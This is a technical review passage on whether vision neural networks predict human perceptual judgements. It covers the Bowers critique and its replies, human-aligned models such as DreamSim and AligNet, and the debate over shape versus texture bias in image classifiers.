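Psychologists have collected many effects that reveal how people see, and a network doesn't need to answer questions to be tested on them. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, restated 13 such effects as comparisons between distances. In the Thatcher effect, someone turns the eyes and mouth of a face upside down. The result looks grotesque, but if the whole picture is then inverted it looks almost normal. For a viewer, then, the altered and unaltered faces are far apart when upright and close together when inverted. With $d$ for the distance between the two faces in a network's responses, the index

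$$\frac{d_{\text{upright}} - d_{\text{inverted}}}{d_{\text{upright}} + d_{\text{inverted}}}$$

is positive if the network shows the effect. Comparing raw pixels gives exactly zero, because turning both pictures over changes nothing about how their pixels differ.

Jacob and colleagues measured such indices at every layer of VGG-16, before and after training on ImageNet, and then in four other trained classifiers. They counted an effect as present if it appeared in the last layer, which determines the network's answer.

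| Effect | Untrained VGG-16 | Five trained classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| A left-right mirror image looks more similar than an upside-down one | No | All |
| Differences in line length count relative to the line's length (Weber's law) | No | All |
| Objects are harder to recognise in unlikely surroundings | No | All |
| The response to several objects is near the average of the responses to each | No | All |
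| Units respond to the relative size of two parts | Yes | All |
| Units selective for few shapes are also selective in other respects | Yes | All |
| Thatcher effect | No | GoogLeNet only |
| Overall shape counts for more than small details | Yes | None |
| 3D shape, overlap, depth order, natural parts, pattern separate from surface | No | None |

The Thatcher result is less favourable to networks than the paper's summary, which lists the effect among those that appear after training for object recognition. In VGG-16, the effect appeared in some middle and later layers, then reversed slightly at the end. A version of the same network trained to recognise faces showed it strongly through to the last layers. The effect evidently depends on both the task a network was trained for and the layer examined.

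Even when a network shows an effect found in people, the effect can be the wrong size. When objects appeared in unlikely surroundings, such as an axe in a supermarket instead of a forest, VGG-16's accuracy fell by 27 percentage points, compared with 13 or 14 for people in two earlier studies. An effect can also appear for a trivial reason. Untrained VGG-16 seemed to average its responses to several objects perfectly, but only because it responded almost identically to every picture, so Jacob and colleagues did not count the effect.

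Most of the missing effects depend on seeing objects as solid things in space. People quickly spot a box turned at a different angle from its neighbours, but are slow to find the same difference in lines when the drawing looks flat. The networks represented the two boxes as no more different from each other than the flat drawings. People also treat a square partly covered by a disc as a whole square, while the networks were influenced more by the changed outline.

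Bowers and colleagues doubt even the apparent matches between networks and human perception. The networks followed Weber's law for line length but not for brightness, and only in late layers, whereas in people it arises early in vision. They also argue that almost any system that learns from photographs would treat left-right reflections as similar, because such reflections are so common. These objections matter less to someone who only needs a distance measure that tracks what viewers report than to someone asking whether networks work like human vision.

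### The replies

The journal published the article by Bowers and colleagues with replies from other researchers, several of whom accepted much of the evidence but not the conclusion. In one reply, Golan, Taylor and colleagues describe neural networks as a language for stating hypotheses, not as one theory that an experiment could refute. A large enough network can carry out practically any computation, so each failure counts against a particular network, and they regard the long list of failures as a sign that the field is testing its models properly. This is a good defence of a research programme, but it does little for someone choosing a proxy, who has to use one particular network with whatever faults it has.

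Others argue that the failures are temporary. In their reply, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos point out that networks improve quickly and that current limits often disappear. Hermann and colleagues blame the training task. Networks can learn 1,000 categories even with randomly shuffled labels, so training them to classify photographs leaves much of their behaviour undetermined. Hermann and colleagues expect networks that learn by moving around and handling objects to rely more on shape and position, because a task such as sitting in a chair depends on these more than on surface texture. This was largely a prediction when they wrote it, supported by some early work with simulated agents.

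A study of gloss, which Anderson, Storrs and Fleming describe in their reply, gives better evidence that the kind of training matters. People misjudge how shiny a surface is, in ways that depend on its shape and the lighting. A network trained to give the correct answer did not predict these mistakes, but networks that learned only to summarise and predict images, without any labels for gloss, made the same pattern of mistakes as people. Training a network to give correct answers can evidently be the wrong choice if the aim is to predict what viewers will say.

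DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues, who include developers of Brain-Score, checked some of the listed failures. They turned one experiment on human shape perception into a benchmark, and some networks came within its noise ceiling. Two other studies had tested networks without collecting human data for comparison. Three more had measured human behaviour, such as reaction times, for which networks have no standard equivalent. These five studies could become proper tests with more work, but until then they are weak evidence that networks and people differ.

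*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that an unfair comparison can make people and networks answer differently even when they see alike. A person has blurred peripheral vision and can give any answer, while a classifier sees every pixel sharply and must choose from a fixed list. Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, or people machine-like ones, before comparing them. Rajalingham and colleagues gave networks a human limit by blurring the edges of the pictures, and the difference remained. Zhou and Firestone (2019) gave people a machine-like limit, asking them to choose among labels for images that look meaningless to people but that networks confidently label. People often picked the network's label. Dujmović and colleagues later found that this agreement was weak and depended heavily on which images and alternative labels the experimenters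 chose.

Funke and colleagues (2021) give a clearer case in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. They found that a network's recognition collapses, as people's does, when the smallest fragments of photographs it can recognise are trimmed slightly further. Earlier work had found this collapse in people but hardly any change in a machine, which looked like a basic difference. That work had tested both on the smallest fragments people could recognise, which were not at the limit of the machine's ability.

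A more basic difficulty, raised by Lonnqvist and colleagues (2021), is that researchers often haven't decided which features of human vision a model should reproduce, so they can't say what would count as failure. For example, whether a good scientific model should reproduce visual illusions is an open question. For a proxy, the answer depends on the task. A network that scores the brightness of a display should make the same mistakes as people viewing the display, but one that counts cells under a microscope should not reproduce human errors.

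In their 2023 review, Wichmann and Geirhos call networks promising but not yet adequate as models of how people recognise objects at a glance. That seems a fair reading of the evidence at the time, and it is compatible with their view that networks are excellent tools.

### What the criticism means for prediction

Bowers and colleagues don't object to ranking networks by their predictions when the goal is engineering, so much of their case doesn't apply to a proxy. The results for single images do matter, because they are failures of prediction. Any of the classifiers that Rajalingham and colleagues tested could have helped a researcher predict which categories people confuse, but all of them would have done poorly at predicting which of ten photographs of a dog people will find hardest to recognise. Many uses of a proxy, such as choosing the best of several generated pictures of the same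 thing, require this second kind of prediction.

Networks can also fail to match people on new kinds of image. They predict people's similarity judgements fairly well for familiar objects, but can do much worse for unfamiliar ones. German and Jacobs (2020) asked people to compare unfamiliar objects built from several parts and seen from different angles. According to Bowers and colleagues, the networks agreed with people on fewer than 58% of judgements, where guessing would give 50%, and did only slightly better than a comparison of pixels. In a similar study by Erdogan and Jacobs (2017), which used new objects made of blocks, the best network reached 64%. A model that worked out the objects' three-dimensional shape before comparing them reached 87%, so the human answers were predictable, but not from the features these networks had learned.

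## The case that reliability has to be trained in with human data

A network can mispredict a human judgement because it lacks the information people use, or because it has that information but gives it too little weight. Researchers who hold the third view think the second problem is common and that training a pretrained network further to reproduce human judgements can correct it. A network trained this way is called a human-aligned model. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?*, write that existing models capture many of the attributes people compare but "improperly weigh these attributes".

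Reweighting the entries of an embedding can change which object is the odd one out. Suppose an embedding has only two entries, one for how green an object looks and one for how animal-like it is. A lizard is (2, 1), a leaf (2, 0) and a dog (0, 1). The cosine similarity is 0.89 for lizard and leaf, 0.45 for lizard and dog, and 0 for leaf and dog, so the network's odd one out is the dog. Most people would probably pick the leaf. Halving the first entry and tripling the second changes the similarities to 0.32, 0.95 and 0, which makes the leaf the odd one out. Reweighting adds no information, so if the embedding had no entry related to being an animal, no choice of weights would help. The third view therefore depends on how much of the information people use is already in the network.

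### Reweighting embeddings to fit the THINGS choices

Muttenthaler and colleagues compared networks with people using odd-one-out choices for the THINGS images. They first read each network's choices directly from its embeddings and examined which properties of the network affected agreement with people. Size and architecture had almost no effect. Networks with different architectures but the same training objective agreed with people about equally often, although their ImageNet accuracies varied widely. Across all the networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out agreement was only 0.099.

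The training objective mattered much more. Copies of ResNet-50 trained with different objectives differed substantially in how well they agreed with people. Among self-supervised networks, those that learned both to match crops of the same photograph and to separate different photographs agreed better with people than those that only learned to match crops, even though the match-only networks scored higher on ImageNet.

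The training data also made a difference. Networks trained on image-text pairs or on JFT-3B, a huge private collection at Google, did best once their embeddings had been adjusted to human choices. Networks trained on EcoSet agreed with people less than ImageNet networks did, even though EcoSet was built partly to produce more human-like vision.

To make the adjustment, Muttenthaler and colleagues multiplied every embedding $x$ by a matrix $W$, which can strengthen, weaken or mix its entries. With $S_{ij} = (Wx_i)\cdot(Wx_j)$ for the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ after this step, the model's probability that people will see $i$ and $j$ as the most similar pair, leaving $k$ as the odd one out, is

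$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}.$$

If the three similarities are 4, 1 and 1, the first pair gets a probability of 91%. Training leaves the network unchanged and adjusts $W$ to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large entries to limit overfitting.

Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted $W$ on some objects and tested it on others. Agreement rose substantially, and the same $W$ also improved agreement on two datasets from a different task, in which people arranged pictures on a screen, placing similar ones close together. With this linear adjustment, the best networks reached 60 to 61.5% on THINGS, roughly four fifths of the way from guessing to the noise ceiling, the highest accuracy any model could reach.

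The rest seems harder to recover. The best networks all scored within this narrow range, even though their training sets varied from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that larger sets would close the gap. When they grouped the triplets by the concept that distinguished the odd one out, networks did well on food and animals but poorly on sports equipment and royal objects, especially if they were trained only on ImageNet. The networks may lack information about the concepts they did poorly on, rather than weight it badly.

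*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) found that fitting $W$ to human choices alone creates a trade-off between agreement with people and the embedding's usefulness for other tasks. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes a second training term that preserves the local similarity structure of the original embedding. Adding this term improved both agreement with people and performance on other tasks.

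### DreamSim and judgements of appearance

THINGS triplets compare different kinds of object, and BAPPS, the dataset behind LPIPS, compares distorted copies of a small image patch. Neither includes judgements of which of two pictures of a dog looks more like a third. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) collected judgements of this intermediate kind in *DreamSim*. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 100,000 triplets, each with a reference picture and two variations generated from the same prompt, "An image of a" followed by a category. The pictures in a triplet therefore show the same sort of thing but differ in pose, viewpoint, colour, shape or number of items.

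For each triplet, people picked which of two variations was more similar to the reference. Fu and colleagues ran ten rounds of voting and discarded a triplet as soon as anyone disagreed with the earlier votes. The second round removed 18,904 triplets. After the tenth round, 20,019 remained, each with at least six unanimous votes, and these make up the NIGHTS dataset. Fu and colleagues paid less than $4,800 for all the votes.

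DreamSim starts from three pretrained networks: CLIP, an open-source counterpart called OpenCLIP, and DINO, a self-supervised network trained on ImageNet. It joins their embeddings end to end into one list of 1,792 numbers and measures the distance between two pictures as one minus the cosine similarity of their lists. For each training triplet, let $d_{\text{chosen}}$ be the distance from the reference to the picture people chose and $d_{\text{other}}$ the distance to the other one. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

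$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; 0.05 - (d_{\text{other}} - d_{\text{chosen}})\bigr).$$

If the chosen picture is at distance 0.30 and the other at 0.32, the loss is 0.03, and training moves the chosen picture closer and the other further away. Once the gap reaches 0.05, the triplet has no further effect. Fu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights and learns a compact correction to them. The correction has about 0.67% as many numbers as the networks have parameters. LoRA gave better agreement than retraining all the weights.

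| Metric | Agreement before tuning | Agreement after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 57.3% | – |
| LPIPS | 70.7% | – |
| DISTS | 86.0% | – |
| CLIP | 83.1% | 93.9% |
| OpenCLIP | 87.6% | 95.5% |
| DINO | 90.1% | 94.6% |
| All three combined (DreamSim) | 90.8% | 96.2% |

These figures come from 2,120 test triplets, on which guessing would give 50%. Tuning raised agreement with people from 90.8% to 96.2%. A small extra network on top of the unchanged embeddings reached only 93.4%, so changing the networks themselves helped more than just adjusting their output.

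Supporters of off-the-shelf networks can point out that DINO agreed with people 90% of the time without being trained on any human judgements. But all the scores are higher than they would be in ordinary use, because NIGHTS contains only triplets on which no voter dissented. This filtering puts the noise ceiling close to 100% and removes the close calls that split human raters, so DreamSim's score of 96% gives little idea of how it would do on them.

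### A teacher network that labels new images

The THINGS choices cover only 1,854 pictures, which is a narrow basis for retraining a whole network. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) used these human choices to fit a teacher network, which then labeled millions of other triplets for training student networks. The method and the generated dataset are both called AligNet. Google DeepMind (2025), where several of the researchers work, announced the paper's publication in *Nature* in November 2025.

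The teacher is SigLIP, an image-text network similar to CLIP, with a linear adjustment like the one above, but trained on probabilities instead of single choices. A statistical model of the THINGS responses estimates how people would divide over each triplet. If they would split two to one, the target for the majority choice is about 67%, not 100%. A penalty keeps the adjustment close to a uniform rescaling, which would not change any image's nearest neighbours. The teacher's agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%.

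Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues then ran the 1.28 million ImageNet photographs through the teacher and grouped those with similar embeddings into clusters. They drew 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probability for each of the three possible pairs, without having people look at the triplets.

Each student learned to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. If $t_1, t_2, t_3$ are the teacher's probabilities for the three pairs and $s_1, s_2, s_3$ the student's, the loss for a triplet is

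$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{3} t_n \log \frac{t_n}{s_n},$$

which is zero when the two sets match and grows as they diverge. Another penalty discouraged the student's weights from moving far from their pretrained values. The students included ImageNet classifiers, self-supervised networks, an image-text network and one trained to write captions.

To test them, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues collected a new set of odd-one-out choices, called Levels, from 473 people. Its triplets are coarse (three photographs from different categories), fine (all three from the same category) or class-boundary (two from one category and one from another). Five people judged each triplet, and the human benchmark is how often one person's choice matched the majority of the other four.

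| Kind of triplet | Networks before training | Networks after training | One person against four others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Class-boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Agreement with people improved most on the coarse triplets. Before training, one standard ImageNet classifier matched people on 36.1% of them, hardly better than guessing. This fits the way classifiers learn, since a classifier has to separate lizards from every other category but doesn't have to place them nearer to dogs than to leaves. That classifier had placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds, and after training it placed them close to other animals. After training, all the students beat the single-rater benchmark on coarse triplets.

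The gains were smaller on fine triplets, and no student reached the human benchmark there. A version of DINO, the best network before training, scored 62.9% both before and after. The best classifier was already above the benchmark on class-boundary triplets, so there was little left to gain. Training with human data therefore helped most with relations that pretraining had left almost unconstrained.

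It also made the networks' uncertainty more like people's. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues measured how evenly each network's similarities were spread over the three pairs and compared this with how long people took to answer. On coarse triplets, the correlation rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51. Researchers could use such a network to identify some of the cases on which people would hesitate and send those to human raters.

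Two general-purpose vision-language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about the same as the better pretrained networks on Levels, or slightly higher, but well below the students. Newer models may do better, but for these two, adding language was not a substitute for training on similarity judgements.

A later comparison by Hebart found similar gains. Agreement with human odd-one-out choices averaged 57.9% across nine AligNet models, up from 48.0% before alignment. The aligned models also predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex better, with an average correlation of 0.40, up from 0.35.

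### Transfer to other judgements

For a model to serve as a general-purpose proxy, this training must also help with judgements beyond those used in it. AligNet students also improved on similarity ratings from 0 to 10 and on the arrangement task, in one case by a factor of 14. That gain is less impressive than it sounds, because a correlation can only grow 14-fold if it starts below about 0.07. A direct test on cases where an aligned model and an unaligned comparison model gave different answers is more convincing, because every participant agreed more often with the aligned model.

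In DreamSim, training on NIGHTS improved nearly every network's agreement with people on BAPPS, but the improvement did not transfer to THINGS, where agreement fell. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that people making quick judgements attend more to appearance than to category. A simpler explanation is that all three pictures in a NIGHTS triplet come from the same category, so the training doesn't reward a network for preserving sensible relations between categories. For questions about kinds of object, DreamSim could be a worse substitute for human raters than one of the unmodified networks.

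Even where transfer succeeds, a specialised metric can still do better. DreamSim's rank correlation with human quality ratings on TID2013 was 0.81, up from 0.76 for the same three networks before tuning. In the same comparison, LPIPS reached 0.84 and FSIM, the hand-made formula, reached 0.85.

These results suggest that human alignment is not a single quantity that training raises or lowers. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) measures agreement with people separately on THINGS, Levels and NIGHTS, and finds that it is generally lower for coarse similarity than for fine similarity. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) treats perceptual judgements, uncertainty and the features people rely on separately, because a model can match people on one but not another.

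### Transfer to other images and tasks

There is less evidence for new types of image. The Levels photographs come from ImageNet, as do the students' training triplets, so Levels tests new judgements more than new images. DreamSim was tested on a larger change, from generated pictures to other sources. Fu and colleagues used several metrics to find the closest matches to a query picture, then asked people which result was most similar. For ImageNet-R, a collection of sketches, cartoons and other renditions of objects, people chose DreamSim's result 36.8% of the time and OpenCLIP's, the next best, 28.7%. For everyday photographs, the figures were 33.6% for DreamSim and 28.1% for DINO.

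Given a line drawing, DreamSim sometimes returned photographs with mostly white or grey backgrounds, because they resembled the blank paper. Pictures of people are another weak point. Fu and colleagues left out prompts such as "man" and "baby", which tended to produce malformed figures, and they regard images containing people as outside the range DreamSim was built for. That excludes a large share of the pictures for which companies might want a proxy.

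Sundaram and colleagues tested whether training on NIGHTS makes a network better at ordinary vision tasks. The results indicate whether the training damages the network's existing abilities, but they don't measure agreement with people. Performance improved on counting objects in 35 of 36 comparisons, on estimating depth in 27 of 36, and on dividing a picture into labelled regions in 16 of 20. Every network got better at finding the same item of clothing in another photograph. Classification of natural photographs mostly got worse, perhaps because pictures that look alike can belong to different categories.

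The effect of training on human judgements depended on which judgements were used. When Sundaram and colleagues replaced the NIGHTS triplets with the same number from other datasets, THINGS triplets made counting and clothing retrieval worse, and BAPPS triplets changed little. The amount of training also mattered. With NIGHTS, clothing retrieval improved quickly, then declined after about 1,000 training steps but stayed above its starting level.

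AligNet also derives from THINGS, yet it improved classification from a single labelled example in 32 of 40 tests. The penalties that keep the network near its original state may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different tasks and numbers of triplets, so these results don't isolate the cause. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) found that aligned models also did better than unaligned ones at a task closer to human vision, working out what people were looking at from their brain signals.

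### Whether human judgements are necessary

*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) challenges the claim that reliability has to come from human similarity data. It trained networks to sort images into very broad classes and compared them with other networks on THINGS. The coarsely trained networks matched human similarity best, although their training included neither the THINGS images nor the categories used in the analysis. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the training objective affects agreement more than size or architecture does.

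If the result holds up, better pretraining could achieve much of what AligNet does for coarse judgements. It would probably help less with NIGHTS, because very broad class labels don't specify pose, colour or the number of items. People's choices remain the most direct source of the right weights for those judgements.

Even after training on human data, the models described here assign the same distance to two pictures whatever else is on the screen, whereas people compare pictures differently depending on the others they see. People may group a tomato with a strawberry because both are red if the third picture is a lime, but because both are food if it is a hammer. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, and *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) reports that models that take such context into account agree better with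 people.

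## Whether networks rely on texture where people rely on shape

In an ordinary photograph, a cat's outline comes with cat fur, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the viewer used shape or texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested people and four image classifiers on pictures whose shape and texture matched different objects. The classifiers were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. People relied on shape, while the networks relied mostly on texture. Many researchers adopted the test as their standard measure of this difference, but others now doubt that it measures it well.

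### The cue-conflict experiment

A cue-conflict image has the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Geirhos and colleagues started from 160 photographs of single objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures. The animal textures were patches of skin or fur, while many of the textures for man-made objects were pictures filled with one kind of object, such as bottles. Both sets covered the same 16 categories: five animals (cat, dog, bear, bird and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). All four networks correctly classified every picture in both sets.

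Style transfer then merged object photographs with texture pictures in pairs. The technique records a classifier's internal responses at each position in the photograph. It also computes Gram matrices from the responses to the texture picture, which record which features occur together but not where. It then adjusts the pixels of a new image step by step until the classifier's responses to that image roughly match both. Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 16 × 16 combinations of shape and texture, or 1,280 in all. Shape and texture came from the same category in 80 of them, which leaves 1,200 images where the two conflict.

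Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 category icons. The instructions asked which object they saw and told them there was no right answer. If $n_{\text{shape}}$ answers name the shape's category and $n_{\text{texture}}$ name the texture's, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}.$$

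The test images combined the shape of one category with the texture of another. Counting only answers that matched one of the two, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. For an image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's top answer was an Indian elephant, followed by a lemur and a black swan.

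Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the training photographs were responsible. To test this, they gave every ImageNet picture the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface detail no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81%. Another network, limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, included the right label in its top five guesses 70% of the time on ordinary ImageNet but only 10% of the time on the stylised pictures. Tiny fragments are evidently enough to do fairly well on ImageNet, so training on it does little to make a network learn more.

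A higher shape bias also came with more human-like mistakes. In their error-consistency study, Geirhos and colleagues compared four networks with people on cue-conflict images. Networks with shape biases of 20.5%, 21.4%, 34.7% and 81.4% had error consistencies of 0.066, 0.068, 0.098 and 0.195. Even the highest consistency is low, but the trend suggested that shape bias might help in choosing a proxy.

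### How the scores rose

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, first tested whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter, with the task of naming either the large letter or the small one. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so nothing in their design prevented them from classifying by shape.

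A network's shape bias depends partly on how it is trained. Developers normally train on random crops, which can cover as little as 8% of a photograph and often cut through an object's outline. Training on central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Hermann and colleagues then combined larger random crops with colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training, which raised it to 62.2%. This network named the shape on 38.3% of images, up from 11.7%, and the texture on 23.3%, down from 48.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

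By 2021, researchers could compare a much wider range of networks, some trained on up to a billion images. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) collected 85,120 responses from 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including the cue-conflict set. The best networks were more accurate than people on most of the sets but made different mistakes from people. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) compared classifiers made from image generators with 52 networks from the 2021 study, most of which were biased towards texture.

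Imagen and Stable Diffusion generate pictures by removing noise, guided by a caption. To classify a picture with one of these generators, Jaini and colleagues add noise to the picture and have the generator remove it once for each category, using the caption "A bad photo of a" followed by the category's name. They then choose the category whose reconstruction is closest to the original picture. A third generator, Parti, directly computes how probable the picture is under each caption.

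| Network | Shape bias | Accuracy on the 17 sets | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| ViT-22B, a classifier trained on 4 billion images | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, one caption per category | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 captions per category | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-L, a smaller classifier | 42% | 73% | 0.21 |
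| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with added noise | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

Individual people scored between 92% and 99%, so all three generators fall within the human range. Jaini and colleagues noticed that the reconstructions had usually lost their texture, and suspect that removing noise favours coarse structure. Low resolution may also have helped Imagen, which received images at 64 by 64 pixels, too small to show much surface detail, but Stable Diffusion reached 93% at 512 by 512. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) also links blurring, which removes fine detail, to more human-like behaviour.

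Vision-language models fall between the classifiers and the generators in shape bias. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) found shape biases of 53% to 74% when models chose from a list of categories. Most scored higher than CLIP's roughly 60%, although many of them use CLIP as their image network. Rewording the question moved the shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72%. Instructions have a limited effect on people too. Participants whom Geirhos and colleagues told to ignore the shape and report the texture still had a shape bias of about 70%.

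*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested 2026 models on seven conflicts other than shape against texture, with ten human answers per image. The most similar conflict uses hybrid images, which combine the coarse pattern of light and dark from one photograph with the fine detail from another. People named the coarse picture 79.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for InternVL3.5-8B, 55.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and 44.1% for Gemma-4-12B. Prompting Gemma-4-12B to use the coarse picture raised its figure only to 56.5%. These models still give fine detail more weight than people do, at least under the study's conditions. The human figure depends on viewing distance and image size, because fine detail disappears when a picture is small or far away.

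### Problems with the images and the formula

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies three flaws in the original experiment. First, style transfer copies colour and pieces of outline along with texture, so a network that answers "bottle" when shown a chair covered in small bottles may be recognising the shape of a bottle. Second, the texture fills the background as well as the object, so the picture contains much more evidence for the texture's category than for the shape's. Third, people answered by clicking icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

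There is good evidence that the background matters. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on stylised pictures did. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022), the shape bias of every model tested rose as the background texture became less noticeable. The effect of the icons is harder to judge, because the experiment in which Burgert and colleagues used written labels contained no conflicting images.

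Another possibility is that people ignored the textures because they couldn't recognise them. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in cue-conflict images. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is full agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If people used the 16 categories equally often, those values mean that two randomly chosen people agreed on about three-quarters of the shapes but only about a third of the textures. People's 95.9% shape bias therefore partly reflects how poorly the images convey texture.

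The formula has a problem of its own, because it ignores every answer that names neither cue. Kim and colleagues compare a model that names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% with one that names them on 80% and 20%:

$$\frac{8}{8 + 2} = \frac{80}{80 + 20} = 0.8$$

Two models can both have a shape bias of 80% even if one of them gives an unrelated answer to nine images out of ten. A model's shape bias can also rise because the model has become worse at recognising texture. Hermann and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 partly on pictures passed through an edge filter, and its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 24.8%. It named the shape only slightly more often (12.8% of images, up from 11.7%) but named the texture less often (38.9%, down from 48.4%). If it had named the shape no more often than before, its shape bias would still have risen to 23.1%.

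Kim and colleagues also object to restricting the labels. If rabbits are not on the list, a network that ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second counts as answering "cat". With all their labels available, ordinary CNNs named the shape on an average of 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture on 21%. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. For the same networks and images, these averages give a shape bias of 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted list.

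### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy a viewer loses when one kind of information is missing, instead of putting two kinds in conflict. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid of squares and shuffled them. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the object's overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the shape of its parts, which they call local shape. To suppress texture, they smoothed away fine detail with a filter that keeps edges fairly sharp. Twenty people saw one version of each photograph for 200 milliseconds, then chose a category or "not clear".

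The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each viewer kept.

| Viewer | Whole object shuffled (3 × 3) | Parts shuffled (6 × 6) | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
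| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. Modern training more than doubled ResNet-50's accuracy on the finely shuffled pictures, and CLIP came close to people in every column. Burgert and colleagues counted an answer only if the network gave it a probability above 50%. Counting the network's top answer instead raised the standard ResNet-50's 28% to 36%, but the pattern stayed the same.

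In the same data, people and networks also differed in the direction that Geirhos and colleagues described. When texture was smoothed away, the standard ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy and people lost only 2%. People lost less under every manipulation, so part of this gap comes from general robustness and has little to do with which cue they prefer. It is fairer to compare how much each manipulation hurt the same viewer, whether human or network. People lost about 11 times as much accuracy from the finely shuffled parts as from smoothed texture, while the networks in the table lost between 3 and 7 times as much. Relative to their sensitivity to shape, all five networks depended more on texture than people did.

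Shuffling squares and smoothing detail may also do unequal damage. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both kinds of manipulation on one scale. Using hand-made image features, they measure how far apart the categories lie compared with the spread within each category. If this ratio is $J_{\text{clean}}$ for the original pictures and $J_{\text{altered}}$ for the altered ones, the damage is

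$$1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}.$$

At equal damage, all five CNNs that Jiang and colleagues tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which reverses the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues. But Jiang and colleagues also changed the manipulations. They warped images instead of shuffling them, and their plain blur softens edges as well as texture. In the example settings they report, four of the five networks lost more accuracy from blur even before damage was matched. The reversal may therefore come from the new manipulations as much as from measuring damage on a common scale.

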